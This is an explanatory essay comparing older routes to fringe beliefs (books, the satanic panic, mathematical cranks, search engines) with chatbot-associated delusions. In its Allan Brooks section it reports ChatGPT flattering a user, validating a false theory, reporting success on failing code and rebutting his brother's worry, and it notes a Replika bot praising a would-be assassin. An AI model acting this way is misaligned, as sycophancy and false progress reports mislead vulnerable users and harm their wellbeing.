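# How fringe beliefs were reinforced before chatbots, and what that implies for blaming chatbots

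## Fringe beliefs, delusions and the question of cause

A fringe belief is one that nearly everyone in the holder's society rejects as unfounded. People acquired such beliefs, and grew certain of them, long before chatbots. They got them from books and pamphlets, later from search engines and recommendation feeds, and from other believers in an online forum, a cult or a single household. Since 2025, journalists and clinicians have described what looks like a new route. Some people talk to a chatbot such as ChatGPT for weeks or months and become convinced that they have discovered the hidden nature of reality, or that the software is conscious and loves them. The media call this "AI psychosis".

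How much blame chatbots deserve depends on what would have happened to the same people without them, and much of the evidence on that comes from the older ways fringe beliefs were reinforced. But the question is vague, because "strange belief" covers everything from a pet theory to a symptom of schizophrenia, and "the chatbot caused it" can mean at least four different things.

### From eccentric theory to delusion

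A retired engineer who is sure that he has refuted Einstein and sends his proof to physics departments holds an eccentric theory. He is almost certainly wrong, but his claim is about the world rather than himself, he can explain what he bases it on, and he may be mentally well.

A conspiracy theory is a claim, contrary to the publicly accepted account, that a group secretly coordinated to bring about an event or situation. One example is the belief that governments used Covid-19 vaccines to implant microchips. Philosophers disagree about whether a conspiracy theory has to be a bad theory. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* (Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett, 2024) describes a neutral definition, under which any theory that names a conspiracy as a salient cause qualifies. The paper assumes a pejorative definition, which also requires some fault in the reasoning, such as a built-in way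 of dismissing counterevidence. The neutral definition has a clear advantage because some secret plots are real, and people have to examine the evidence to find out which ones.

Psychiatrists use the term "overvalued idea", but they define it in different ways. The review *Overvalued Ideas* describes a false or exaggerated belief that the person holds less intensely than a delusion. It gives the American Psychological Association's example of a person who believes that an organisation could not do without them, which is an ordinary thought that may be partly true but has become exaggerated. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, a paper on violent extremists, uses different criteria to distinguish overvalued ideas from delusions. An overvalued idea is one that other people in the holder's culture or subculture share, and the holder defends it with relish.

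A delusion is a fixed belief that a person holds against strong contrary evidence and that the person's culture or subculture does not share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) describes a woman who believed that a man was pursuing her and sending proof of his love through car license plates and the color purple, while relatives, classmates and neighbors plotted to keep them apart. Her delusion involves a conspiracy, but one centered on her. A delusion does not have to be false. A man can have the delusion that his wife is unfaithful and happen to be right, because the belief is a delusion on account of how he holds it. The American Psychiatric Association has moved partway towards this view. The main text of the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not yield to conflicting evidence and omits the word "false",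 although the glossary keeps it.

Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett point out that that wording fits a committed conspiracy theorist just as well. They also reject the other obvious ways of distinguishing delusions from conspiracy beliefs. Strangeness doesn't distinguish them, since the belief that leading Democrats are Satan-worshipping cannibals is as bizarre as most delusions. Harm doesn't either, because some delusions give their holders comfort or meaning, and some conspiracy beliefs hurt the people who hold them. They conclude that neither kind of belief is, in general, a malfunction in how people form or hold beliefs. They limit the argument to delusions with a single theme, and they allow that something else in the person may still be disordered.

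Clinicians take a more practical approach and look beyond the belief itself. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* recommends looking for other signs of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality whose symptoms include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought. A chatbot transcript is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody is ill, even though it can show what they believe and how firmly.

### The exemption for shared beliefs

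Under the definition in the DSM glossary, a belief is a delusion only if it is "not one ordinarily accepted by other members of the person's culture or subculture". The glossary gives an article of religious faith as the example of a belief this condition excludes. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, has a similar condition.

Without the clause, a psychiatrist would have to diagnose whole congregations. A better reason for the clause is that it works as a rough test of where a belief came from. Somebody who learned a doctrine from parents and neighbors acquired it the way people learn most things, by trusting those around them, so the doctrine is little evidence of how that person's mind is working. Another explanation is needed when somebody becomes convinced, alone, that license plates carry love letters.

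The clause exempting beliefs shared by a person's culture or subculture is only a rough test of delusion. The cognitive scientist Max Coltheart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks whether a belief held by an entire community might still be delusional. Nobody has said how large a subculture must be, either. A study of mind-control websites exposed this difficulty, because the internet had allowed people with the same private conviction to find one another and form a subculture. Read literally, the clause implies that a patient stops being delusional once he meets enough people who agree with him.

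A chatbot gives its user agreement without a community. No other person shares the belief, so the exemption for shared beliefs does not apply, yet the belief may feel shared. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, the philosophers Nielsen and Osler (2026) call the result "existential drift": the user settles into an increasingly private reality while the conversation keeps them feeling rooted in a common one. Nielsen and Osler stress that a person can drift in this way without delusions or psychosis. Their account is a proposal about experience, and they offer no measurements for it.

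### What "AI psychosis" refers to, and why clinicians dispute it

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes the phenomenon as the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms in association with intensive or prolonged use of generative AI. Most reported cases begin with everyday use. Three themes recur: a spiritual awakening or messianic mission, a sentient or godlike AI, and a romance that the user believes the AI returns. Delusions are the main symptom, while hallucinations are rare and the disorganized speech typical of schizophrenia is not prominent. This is one reason some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

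Nielsen and Osler argue that the label covers too much. They criticize a 2025 definition by Au Yeung and others that included any adverse psychological symptom following heavy use. Under that definition, a person with an anxiety disorder whose insomnia got worse would count as a case of psychosis. The 2026 definition is narrow enough to avoid this objection, but it is still open to another, which goes back to the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, who separated what an experience is about from what kind of experience it is. The conviction that the neighbors are spying occurs in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, and these conditions may need different treatment. Grouping patients because they have delusions about AI is therefore no more useful than grouping them because they have delusions about neighbors.

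Nielsen and Osler object more to the term "AI-induced psychosis" because it assumes the cause, and they compare it to "job loss psychosis". They add that if chatbots could cause psychosis on their own, clinics would probably have seen far more of it, given how many people use chatbots. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that he expected a wave of patients but it never came. This is decent evidence against a large effect on healthy people, though an ordinary clinic could easily miss a small one.

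Au Yeung and colleagues defend the label, arguing that a recognized name would prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use, give researchers common criteria and push developers to act. Their own term is "AI-associated psychosis", which indicates that AI use and psychosis occurred together but leaves the cause open. Even Nielsen and Osler grant that a provocative term can help hold companies to account. But Torous says that because any involvement of AI now attracts the label, people whose psychosis a chatbot may really have induced are being overlooked.

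### Four roles for a chatbot

Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux responded in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 by dividing the label into categories according to what the chatbot does. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues have since used those categories to sort patient records in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026).

A chatbot is a catalyst when it brings on psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them, such as a person at no particular risk who falls ill after starting to use one. Torous considers this very rare and very hard to prove. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists the first published clinical case of new-onset psychosis associated with AI. That patient later relapsed after returning to the chatbot, but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, so the chatbot's effect cannot be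 separated from the effect of stopping the medication.

A chatbot acts as an amplifier when it worsens symptoms that already exist. Torous imagines a patient who is managing a diagnosed illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night. They also stop seeing people, and the illness flares.

A chatbot acting as a co-author builds a harmful story with the user over many exchanges, and sometimes the user acts on it. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen. He had told his companion on the chatbot app Replika that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed.

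In the remaining role, the chatbot is the object of the delusion. For example, a person in the early stages of schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Torous says the schizophrenia will probably continue to develop even without the chatbot.

The scheme improves on a single label, but its four categories describe different things and can overlap. Whether a chatbot was a catalyst or an amplifier depends on the patient's history, while "object" describes what the delusion is about and "co-author" describes how it grew. If someone with no history of illness came to believe, through a month of conversation with a chatbot, that it was a god, the chatbot would be a catalyst, an object and a co-author. Bergson and colleagues still gave each patient a single role. Their raters agreed 83.3% of the time, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated the system clinically.

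### Supplying a delusion and helping to cause one

People had delusions about machines long before machines could converse. In 1810 John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, a patient who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him through magnetically charged gases. No such machine existed, so it cannot have made him ill. Matthews drew the content of his delusion from contemporary technology, but its cause lay elsewhere. In 1919 the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who attributed their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations to an "influencing machine". They imagined it as built from the most advanced technology of the day, but its workings remained mysterious.

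Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026) collect later evidence in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*. In Slovenian psychiatric files from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became significantly more common after radio and television arrived. Delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar also increased over the century in American files from 1913 to 1999. A report of an internet delusion followed in the late 1990s. Among patients at one American outpatient program between 2016 and 2024, 104 of the 201 with delusions described technological ones, and the odds of such a delusion rose by about 15% with each year of admission. This trend is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1% to 31%), but its direction matches the older files.

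Psychiatrists call this shaping of an illness by its surroundings "pathoplasticity". The strongest evidence for it comes from patients who had delusions about the internet although they had no experience of it or of computers. Using the technology cannot have caused those delusions, but hearing about it was enough to supply their content.

So a rise in delusions about a technology is no evidence that the technology makes people ill. The American figure is a share of people who already had delusions, and it would rise just as fast if patients who once blamed the radio now blamed their phones. Bergson and colleagues count patients whose chatbot use made their psychosis worse separately from those whose delusions feature AI but whose records mention no chatbot use. Conversely, a chatbot that keeps somebody awake for a week might help bring on an episode in which every delusion is about the neighbors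 rather than technology.

Well before chatbots, some clinicians suspected that the internet did more than supply the content of delusions. *Ever-present threats from information technology* (Mason, Stevenson and Freedman, 2014) describes a dispute between psychiatrists who saw internet delusions as ordinary persecutory delusions with modern content and others who thought the internet had changed their form or origin. In 2011, Israeli psychiatrists had described three patients with no psychiatric history who became psychotic during intense online relationships with strangers. Three cases with no comparison group cannot show whether the relationship brought on the illness or the developing illness led the patient into the relationship. The cases are still suggestive, because each patient was in contact with someone who replied.

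Torous can truthfully tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but he cannot say the same of a chatbot, because chatbots reply to everyone. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, regard the phenomenon as familiar illness in a new medium, but they too concede that a conversational medium may carry a different risk. Augustin and colleagues propose that delusions about technology are giving way to delusions that people build by talking with it. They leave open whether this is a new mechanism or more of an old one.

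### Four meanings of "the chatbot caused it"

The weakest claim someone might make in blaming a chatbot for a belief is that it introduced an idea the user had neither held nor suspected. A complete transcript can largely settle this, since it shows who said what first. It cannot show whether the user would soon have found the same idea in a library.

A different claim is that the chatbot made the user more convinced of something they already suspected, which is what "reinforcement" means. This doesn't require illness, and can happen to the engineer who thinks he has refuted Einstein as easily as to a patient.

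The claim that the chatbot triggered an illness is much stronger. It means that a psychotic episode would not have occurred without the chatbot, or would have occurred later. Hastening an episode that was already coming is very different from causing one that would never have happened. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor told Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can spark the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions. The claim that a chatbot triggered an illness is also the most exposed to selection, the tendency of people already inclined to a belief or an illness to seek out the medium that later gets the blame. Nielsen and Osler raise the possibility that existing vulnerabilities lead some users into more intense conversations.

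Finally, the chatbot may have led to an act, even though the belief, and perhaps the illness, could be entirely the user's own. In Torous's account of the Windsor case, for example, the chatbot helped turn a plan into action, but the account leaves open where the plan came from.

All four claims can be made about a book, a forum or a domineering relative, so these can be compared with chatbots. Augustin and colleagues arrange the digital routes by how far they adapt to the individual. A static website shows everyone the same page, a social media feed selects content for each user, and a chatbot writes for each user. Adaptation doesn't fully distinguish the routes, because the people in some older routes can also answer, and they can object or take offense. Four features separate the routes reasonably well.

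| Route | Does it reply? | Does it adapt to the person? | Who else is present? | What does dissent cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book or pamphlet | No | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| Search engine | Only with results | To the words of the query, and somewhat to past use | Nobody | Nothing |
| Recommendation feed | No | Yes, to what the person watches and clicks | Other viewers, at a distance | Nothing |
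| Online group | Yes | Partly | Many people, mostly strangers | Ridicule or a ban |
| Cult | Yes | Partly, within a fixed doctrine | A leader and fellow members | Often friends, family or a home |
| Close relative | Yes | Yes | One person, with few outsiders | Strain or a break in the relationship |
| Chatbot | Yes, at any hour | Yes, with every message | Usually nobody | Nothing |

The chatbot's row is an unusual mixture, because a chatbot answers as a relative would but leaves the user as alone as a reader. Unlike a cult member, the user can disagree without consequences, but one who never does may go for weeks without hearing an objection from anyone.

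## Books and self-published theories

A book is the simplest of these routes because it never replies and gives every reader the same words. Yet books have made many people certain of things they had only half suspected.

### How a text strengthens a belief

Suppose a reader has felt uneasy for years without knowing why. A book can give her a name for the unease and a story about where it came from. She may then start to see bad dreams, a fear of cellars and an old quarrel with her mother as evidence for that story. Print also carries authority. A publisher has paid for the book, a doctor's name may be on the cover, and the shop has shelved it under non-fiction, so she assumes somebody checked the contents.

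Readers themselves make much of the connection between a book's general claims and their own lives. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, which he had assembled mostly from an astrology book, and told them that each sketch was individual. On average they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. A symptom checklist in a self-help book can seem personal in the same way if most people have a few of the symptoms.

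But a book cannot address one reader's particular doubt. If she remembers spending the summer in question at her grandmother's house, the book won't explain that away, so she has to find an explanation herself, ask somebody, or give up the story. Authors can answer only the objections that reach them, and only in a later edition.

### The books behind the satanic panic

In the 1980s many people in North America, and later in Britain and Australia, came to believe that secret networks of satanists were abusing and sacrificing children. Accounts of this panic usually begin with Lawrence Pazder, a psychiatrist in Victoria, British Columbia, who in 1976 was treating Michelle Smith for depression after a miscarriage. She told him she had something important to say but could not remember what it was. By his own account, Pazder then spent more than 600 hours over 14 months using hypnosis to help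 her remember. Smith came to describe a satanic cult that had tortured her when she was five, killed babies in front of her, and held an 81-day ceremony at which Satan appeared. The belief had therefore developed in conversation before the two published her story as *Michelle Remembers* in 1980.

*Maclean's* magazine ran a skeptical article in October 1980, days before the book's official publication date. Smith's father denied the accusations against her late mother, and the reporter noticed that the book left out Smith's two sisters. Later investigators found no sign of a long absence in her school's yearbooks. One advantage of print is that all readers have the same text, so one reporter can check it for all of them. But the *Maclean's* article attracted little attention, and Pazder became an authority on ritual abuse.

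Lawrence Pazder, who wrote *Michelle Remembers* with Michelle Smith, advised in 1984 on the McMartin case, in which prosecutors accused the staff of a California preschool of abusing the children. He appeared on the television program *20/20* the next year and taught seminars for police. By 1987 he reported spending a third of his time consulting on such cases. Some prosecutors used the book as a guide when preparing charges. Before the child abuse prosecutions in Kern County, California, several social workers reportedly attended a training seminar that used it as teaching material. In 1989 Oprah Winfrey had Smith on her talk show and presented her story as fact.

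By then, someone could pick up the belief without reading the book. The people who passed it on, unlike the book, could also respond to their listeners. For example, a social worker who knew the story could ask a child a leading question, hear a hesitant answer and ask again.

*The Courage to Heal* (1988) extended the idea to people who had no memory of abuse. Ellen Bass, a poet, and Laura Davis, her student, wrote it for survivors of child sexual abuse. Neither had any training in psychology. They told readers that a person could have forgotten the abuse completely, and that common troubles such as depression, anxiety or heavy drinking might be signs of it. They discouraged readers from questioning their recovered memories. The first edition included a chapter on satanic ritual abuse and cited *Michelle Remembers* with approval. An essay in the New York Review of Books called it the most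 influential document of the recovered-memory movement.

In *The reality of repressed memories*, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus (1993) accepted that the book comforted people living with memories of abuse, but worried about its effect on readers who had no such memories. She and Jacqueline Pickrell later tested how a false memory might form. They gave 24 adults short written accounts of childhood events, supposedly from a relative. One of these, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. In follow-up interviews, six of the 24 still said they remembered it, fully or in part. So a written story can produce a false memory in some people when a relative vouches for it and an interviewer keeps asking, though getting lost is far more ordinary than a satanic ceremony.

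An Australian group that campaigned against recovered-memory accusations linked *The Courage to Heal* to nearly half of the false accusations it examined. That figure is weak evidence, because the group had an interest in the result and a bestseller would turn up in many cases anyway. Many readers also had a therapist who used the book with them. In Scientific American's *False Memories*, Loftus says poor practice by therapists contributed to false memories.

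The McMartin prosecution ended in 1990 without a conviction. Kern County juries did convict, but courts later overturned most of the verdicts. In *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse*, the FBI agent Kenneth Lanning (1992) wrote that hundreds of people were alleging tens of thousands of murders, with "little or no corroborative evidence". In Britain, the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine investigated the satanic allegations for the government and concluded in 1994 that they had no basis.

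Lanning had spent years investigating child sexual abuse and did not doubt that it was common. In a later version of his guide, which the website A Study of Gothic Subculture reproduces, he writes that other experts believed the accusers because people who had never met were telling the same story. This was his main reason to doubt them. Strangers who have read the same book, or talked to therapists who have read it, will tell similar stories whether or not the events took place.

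A similar panic might have happened without either book. Smith's memories resembled scenes from *The Exorcist* and other popular works of the time, and some Christian fundamentalists were already spreading fear of satanic crime. But the books gave therapists, police and accusers a script they could all follow. Most of the books' harm came through people with the power to question a child, treat a patient or bring a charge.

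### The solitary theorist

Other people write the text themselves. Mathematicians know a good deal about them, because amateurs with a proof tend to send it to mathematicians.

Augustus De Morgan called such people "paradoxers" in *A Budget of Paradoxes* (1872). One of the most persistent was James Smith, a Liverpool merchant who was sure that pi, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, is exactly 3⅛ (it is about 3.1416). Smith assumed this value, then showed that every other value contradicted it. Mathematicians wrote back to him but didn't change his mind, and he published one of these correspondences as a book.

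Martin Gardner's *In the Name of Science* (1952) treats isolation as the most important mark of a crank. Gardner meant a lack of useful contact with other researchers, so even a crank living in a city could be isolated. His typical crank also considers himself a genius, believes that ignorant experts are persecuting him, attacks the most famous scientists, and writes in his own jargon.

Underwood Dudley, who published *Mathematical Cranks* in 1992, studied people who try to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Pierre Wantzel had proved in 1837 that no such method exists. A trisector's drawing can still be accurate to a tiny fraction of a degree, so measuring it seems to confirm his method. Many of Dudley's trisectors were retired men who had first heard of the problem at school. An engineer whose work appears in *Mathematical Cranks* unsuccessfully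 sued Dudley for calling him a crank.

A theory could easily harden under these conditions. A man who works alone has nobody to point out the mistake in the first week, when he would lose only an afternoon's work by dropping the idea. By the time he writes to a professor ten years later, giving up would mean that he had wasted those years. The professor rarely answers, because finding the error in forty pages takes hours and brings no reward. Silence may mean that the proof is worthless, but the man can also take it to mean that the professor could not refute it. Then he pays to have it printed under his name, and after that he would have to back down in public.

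However, De Morgan, Gardner and Dudley mostly heard about people who persisted with their ideas. Someone who found a mistake in their own proof within days had no reason to write to them. Their collections therefore show what it looks like when an odd idea becomes a fixed belief, but they cannot show how often this happens.

The web let people publish their theories without paying a printer. In 1997 Gene Ray put up Time Cube, a single, very long page on which he argued that four separate days take place during each rotation of the Earth. He made up much of the vocabulary and left many of the terms undefined. He called himself the wisest man on Earth, accused scientists of conspiring to omit his theory, and declared that a psychiatrist examining him could only judge him schizophrenic. These claims gave him an answer to almost any critic. He offered as much as $10,000 to anyone who could prove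 him wrong. When he repeated the offer in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2002, no professor attempted it.

Time Cube became famous mainly as a joke. Ray had many readers but nothing like Pazder's police seminars, and the theory never became a movement. When he died in 2015, he was still listed as its discoverer and only real authority.

### Allan Brooks and chronoarithmics

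The best-documented case of a chatbot persuading a user that he had made a mathematical discovery also began with pi. On May 6, 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT to explain it. Brooks had not finished high school and had no history of mental illness. According to Michigan Public (2026), he had been asking ChatGPT questions for a couple of years, such as whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog.

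DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reprints a New York Times investigation based on Brooks's complete chat history. Brooks remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". In *Man vs. Machine*, Milton (2026) counts only 36 messages between Brooks's first question about pi and a reply that put Brooks ahead of some of the most advanced thinkers in physics. Brooks and ChatGPT developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT then told Brooks that the theory had broken the encryption that protects payments and secure communications. Brooks was warning the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police nine days after the question about pi.

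De Morgan would have recognized much of this. An amateur has a big idea about pi, names it and writes to the authorities. Almost nobody answers, and he takes the silence as a sign of how important the idea is. Brooks even had the familiar sense of unused talent, telling ChatGPT that he had always felt destined for something greater.

The speed was new. Brooks spent some 300 hours in the conversation over about three weeks, typing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million. That is about a hundred hours a week, compared with about ten for Pazder and his patient. Brooks was also eating little and sleeping badly, which probably impaired his judgment.

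ChatGPT also did, or appeared to do, the technical work. It wrote real programs at first, but when they made little progress it reported success anyway, and Brooks could not read the code. The mathematician Terence Tao, who reviewed the material for the Times, said that ChatGPT mixed the precise mathematical meanings of words with looser ones, and that long, orderly replies with numbered lists look rigorous to somebody who cannot check them. When Brooks accidentally wrote "chromoarithmics", ChatGPT adopted the new spelling, as Futurism points out. James Smith had to do his own arithmetic, and amateurs before chatbots had to learn some mathematics to produce pages that looked like mathematics, which gave them a chance to find their mistakes.

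Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran OpenAI's own safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of them and flattered him as unique in 91%. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Adler told the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2025) that OpenAI had tools that could detect the excessive validation but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system.

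People may also give more weight to praise from a computer than to praise from a friend. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to a Russian television hoax of the early 1990s, in which a performance artist argued that Lenin had turned into a mushroom. Many viewers believed him because they were used to dignified state television. The post suggests that some people give AI the same kind of official standing. Readers trust print in much the same way. But Brooks also had encouragement from people. His best friend told him he might be onto something, and several friends got caught up in the excitement. He was isolated only in Gardner's sense, in that nobody around him could judge the mathematics.

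ChatGPT differed from a book most in how it dealt with Brooks's doubts. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. When he objected that he had never finished high school, it listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. When the experts did not write back, it attributed their silence to the seriousness of his findings. After his brother told him that he seemed manic, ChatGPT wrote a long message, with headings, explaining why his brother thought so and why that was wrong. Bass and Davis added a chapter answering their critics six years after *The Courage to Heal* came out, whereas Brooks got an answer to his own worry whenever he asked for one.

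Specialists disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist, who began seeing him in July, after the episode was over, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks says he had smoked cannabis for decades without similar trouble.

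Brooks's theory also collapsed far sooner than James Smith's or Gene Ray's. By late May, he had written to dozens of junior researchers about a supposed message from aliens, and he could not understand why none of them was curious. Their silence weakened his belief instead of strengthening it. On May 24 he described the work to Gemini, Google's chatbot, as a neutral hypothetical, and it put the chance that the discovery was real near zero. About a week earlier, he had asked Gemini a more leading question, and it had answered that such a feat would make him a genius almost without precedent.

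A second chatbot is not much of a safeguard by itself. When the Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of the conversation, both continued it much as ChatGPT had. Gemini probably helped Brooks because he started a new conversation and asked a better question. Some people also take longer than three weeks to give up such beliefs. Tom Millar, a former correctional officer with post-traumatic stress disorder, came to believe in the spring of 2025 that he was a visionary physicist, after ChatGPT praised his theory of the Big Bang. According to Milton, he gave up the belief only in October, after his wife had left him.

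Brooks would probably never have developed a theory without ChatGPT. He had no earlier one, and people usually make remarks like his about dimensions once and forget them. But a relative of the Astral Codex Ten blogger had a theory before he used chatbots. The relative, who is happily married and retired from a successful business, believes that the usual theory of evolution cannot work and has an alternative based on quantum mechanics. He seemed to have dropped it for years, but he has returned to it with the help of chatbots, which make the research and writing much easier. The blogger admits that he would have blamed the chatbot for the whole theory if he had known the man less well.

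## Search engines and recommendation feeds

Unlike a book, a search engine lets a reader type in a particular doubt and get an answer within a second. But the answer depends on the words she types, and people who suspect something often include that suspicion in their search.

### From suspicion to query

Suppose a man has felt tired for weeks and wonders whether the phone mast near his new flat is the cause. He searches for "phone mast tiredness" rather than "causes of tiredness", which would bring up anemia and poor sleep. The search engine ranks pages largely by how well they match the query, and pages about anemia rarely mention masts. He finds accounts from people who felt exhausted after moving near a mast. This makes him more confident, and he next searches for "phone mast radiation poisoning". His wording slants the results even if the search engine doesn't personalize them.

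Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested each step of this process in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They separate two habits that psychologists group together as confirmation bias. One is asking questions that invite a yes, as the man with the phone mast does. The other is paying attention only to agreeable evidence when the evidence is mixed. Better search results would help people who ask slanted questions, but not people who ignore whatever they dislike.

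In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and then wrote the query they would use to learn more about each. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each query leaned. On every topic, queries tended to lean towards what people already believed, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. Most queries were neutral, and the share that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of the coronavirus.

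The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 other people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had written their query to confirm a belief, so most people who search narrowly apparently do not mean to.

Leung and Urminsky tested the effect of slanted queries by assigning them at random. For example, some people had to search Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad", and then everyone rated their opinion. Across the six topics, 1,658 people took part, and on every topic the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of their assigned queries. The table gives the size of each gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

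| Topic | Correlation between belief and own query | Gap after opposite Google queries (*d*) | Gap after opposite ChatGPT queries (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 0.13 | 1.08 | Same direction |
| Future gas prices | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Economic effects of coronavirus | 0.24 | 0.50 | Not tested |
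| Effects of bitcoin on society | 0.21 | 0.69 | Not tested |

To test whether the wording of a query could sway people by itself, Leung and Urminsky gave 251 people the same balanced results on caffeine but told them that the results came from different queries. Beliefs did not differ between the groups, so the slant of the results must have caused the gaps in belief.

In the ChatGPT test, 774 people read the chatbot's answer to one of the queries on the first four topics. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, yet opinions moved apart. The gap was about the same as Google's for gas prices, larger for crime and much smaller for nuclear energy. So a single chatbot answer can slant a person's view roughly as a page of search results does. However, participants read a ready-made answer from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and could not reply to it, so the test does not measure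 the effect of a conversation.

These experiments exaggerate what happens when people search freely, because most people do not type "nuclear energy is bad". In a study closer to ordinary life, Leung and Urminsky had 751 people write their own query about caffeine, then let some of them use it and gave the rest a balanced one. Each extra point of prior belief went with 0.64 extra points afterwards among people who used their own query, and 0.55 among those given the balanced one. Prior beliefs therefore largely persisted with either query, and the query's slant explained only a small part of that persistence.

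Even so, a slanted search can affect what people do. Leung and Urminsky assigned 346 Dutch students to look up either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then offered them an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

In a small study of 130 people, searching a second time did not weaken the influence of earlier beliefs. Asking people beforehand to imagine what the opposite query would have turned up roughly halved the gap. Changing the results worked better. In one study, Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that secretly gave some people balanced results on whether thinking ability declines with age, whatever they had typed. These people ended up 0.6 points more positive about aging minds, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw results for their own queries. A chatbot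 instructed to give several perspectives produced almost the same difference when compared with one that gave only the most relevant answer. People rated the broad and narrow answers as equally useful.

A balanced page of search results can change people's opinions without making them more accurate. Caffeine has both benefits and risks, so a balanced page about it is informative. But when one side of a question is fabricated, Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that a balanced page could introduce the fabrication to people who had never heard of it. They also expect less effect on people who hold strong views, so their studies are better evidence of how a vague suspicion grows than of how a settled fringe belief persists.

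### Data voids

Search engines offer some protection against eccentric material. Bell (2007) pointed out that Google counts a page's popularity when ranking it, so someone looking for general health information is unlikely to come across obviously false pages early on. One study he cites found that Google's ranking of depression websites largely matched an independent rating of their quality.

This protection depends on there being good pages that match the query. A data void is a topic or phrase for which a search engine has little credible material to return, so unreliable pages rise to the top. Some voids arise because respectable outlets have not covered a rumor or fact-checkers have not yet reached it. Others are partly deliberate, as when a publisher coins a phrase, repeats it across its stories and encourages readers to look it up. Sites that copy one another's stories then fill the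 results with what looks like independent confirmation.

A 2021 article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) recorded what people typed when they tried to check the claim. Of the queries that used the article's phrase "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable news site, while none of the queries that used "famine" without "engineered" did.

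### Searching to check the news

Guides to spotting misinformation commonly advise people to search for a suspicious story before believing it. Aslett and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021. They sent participants popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, in most of the experiments within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer.

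In the first experiment, Aslett and colleagues encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before deciding whether an article was true. This group rated false or misleading articles as true about 36% of the time, compared with about 30% for the control group. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%.

The next experiment tested whether searching could change a judgment people had already made. Of those who had correctly called an article false, 17.6% switched to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false". Searching still increased belief in false articles when new participants evaluated the same articles months later, after fact-checkers had had time to respond. A fourth experiment, on articles about Covid-19, gave a similar result.

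In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the Google results that people saw. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points overall, but the rise was concentrated among people who saw at least one unreliable news site for every ten links. Searching did not increase belief among people whose results came only from very reliable sites.

People's own queries partly explain who got the poor results. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these brought up at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste the headline. Aslett and colleagues did not assign search results at random, so the people who got poor results might have been easier to convince anyway.

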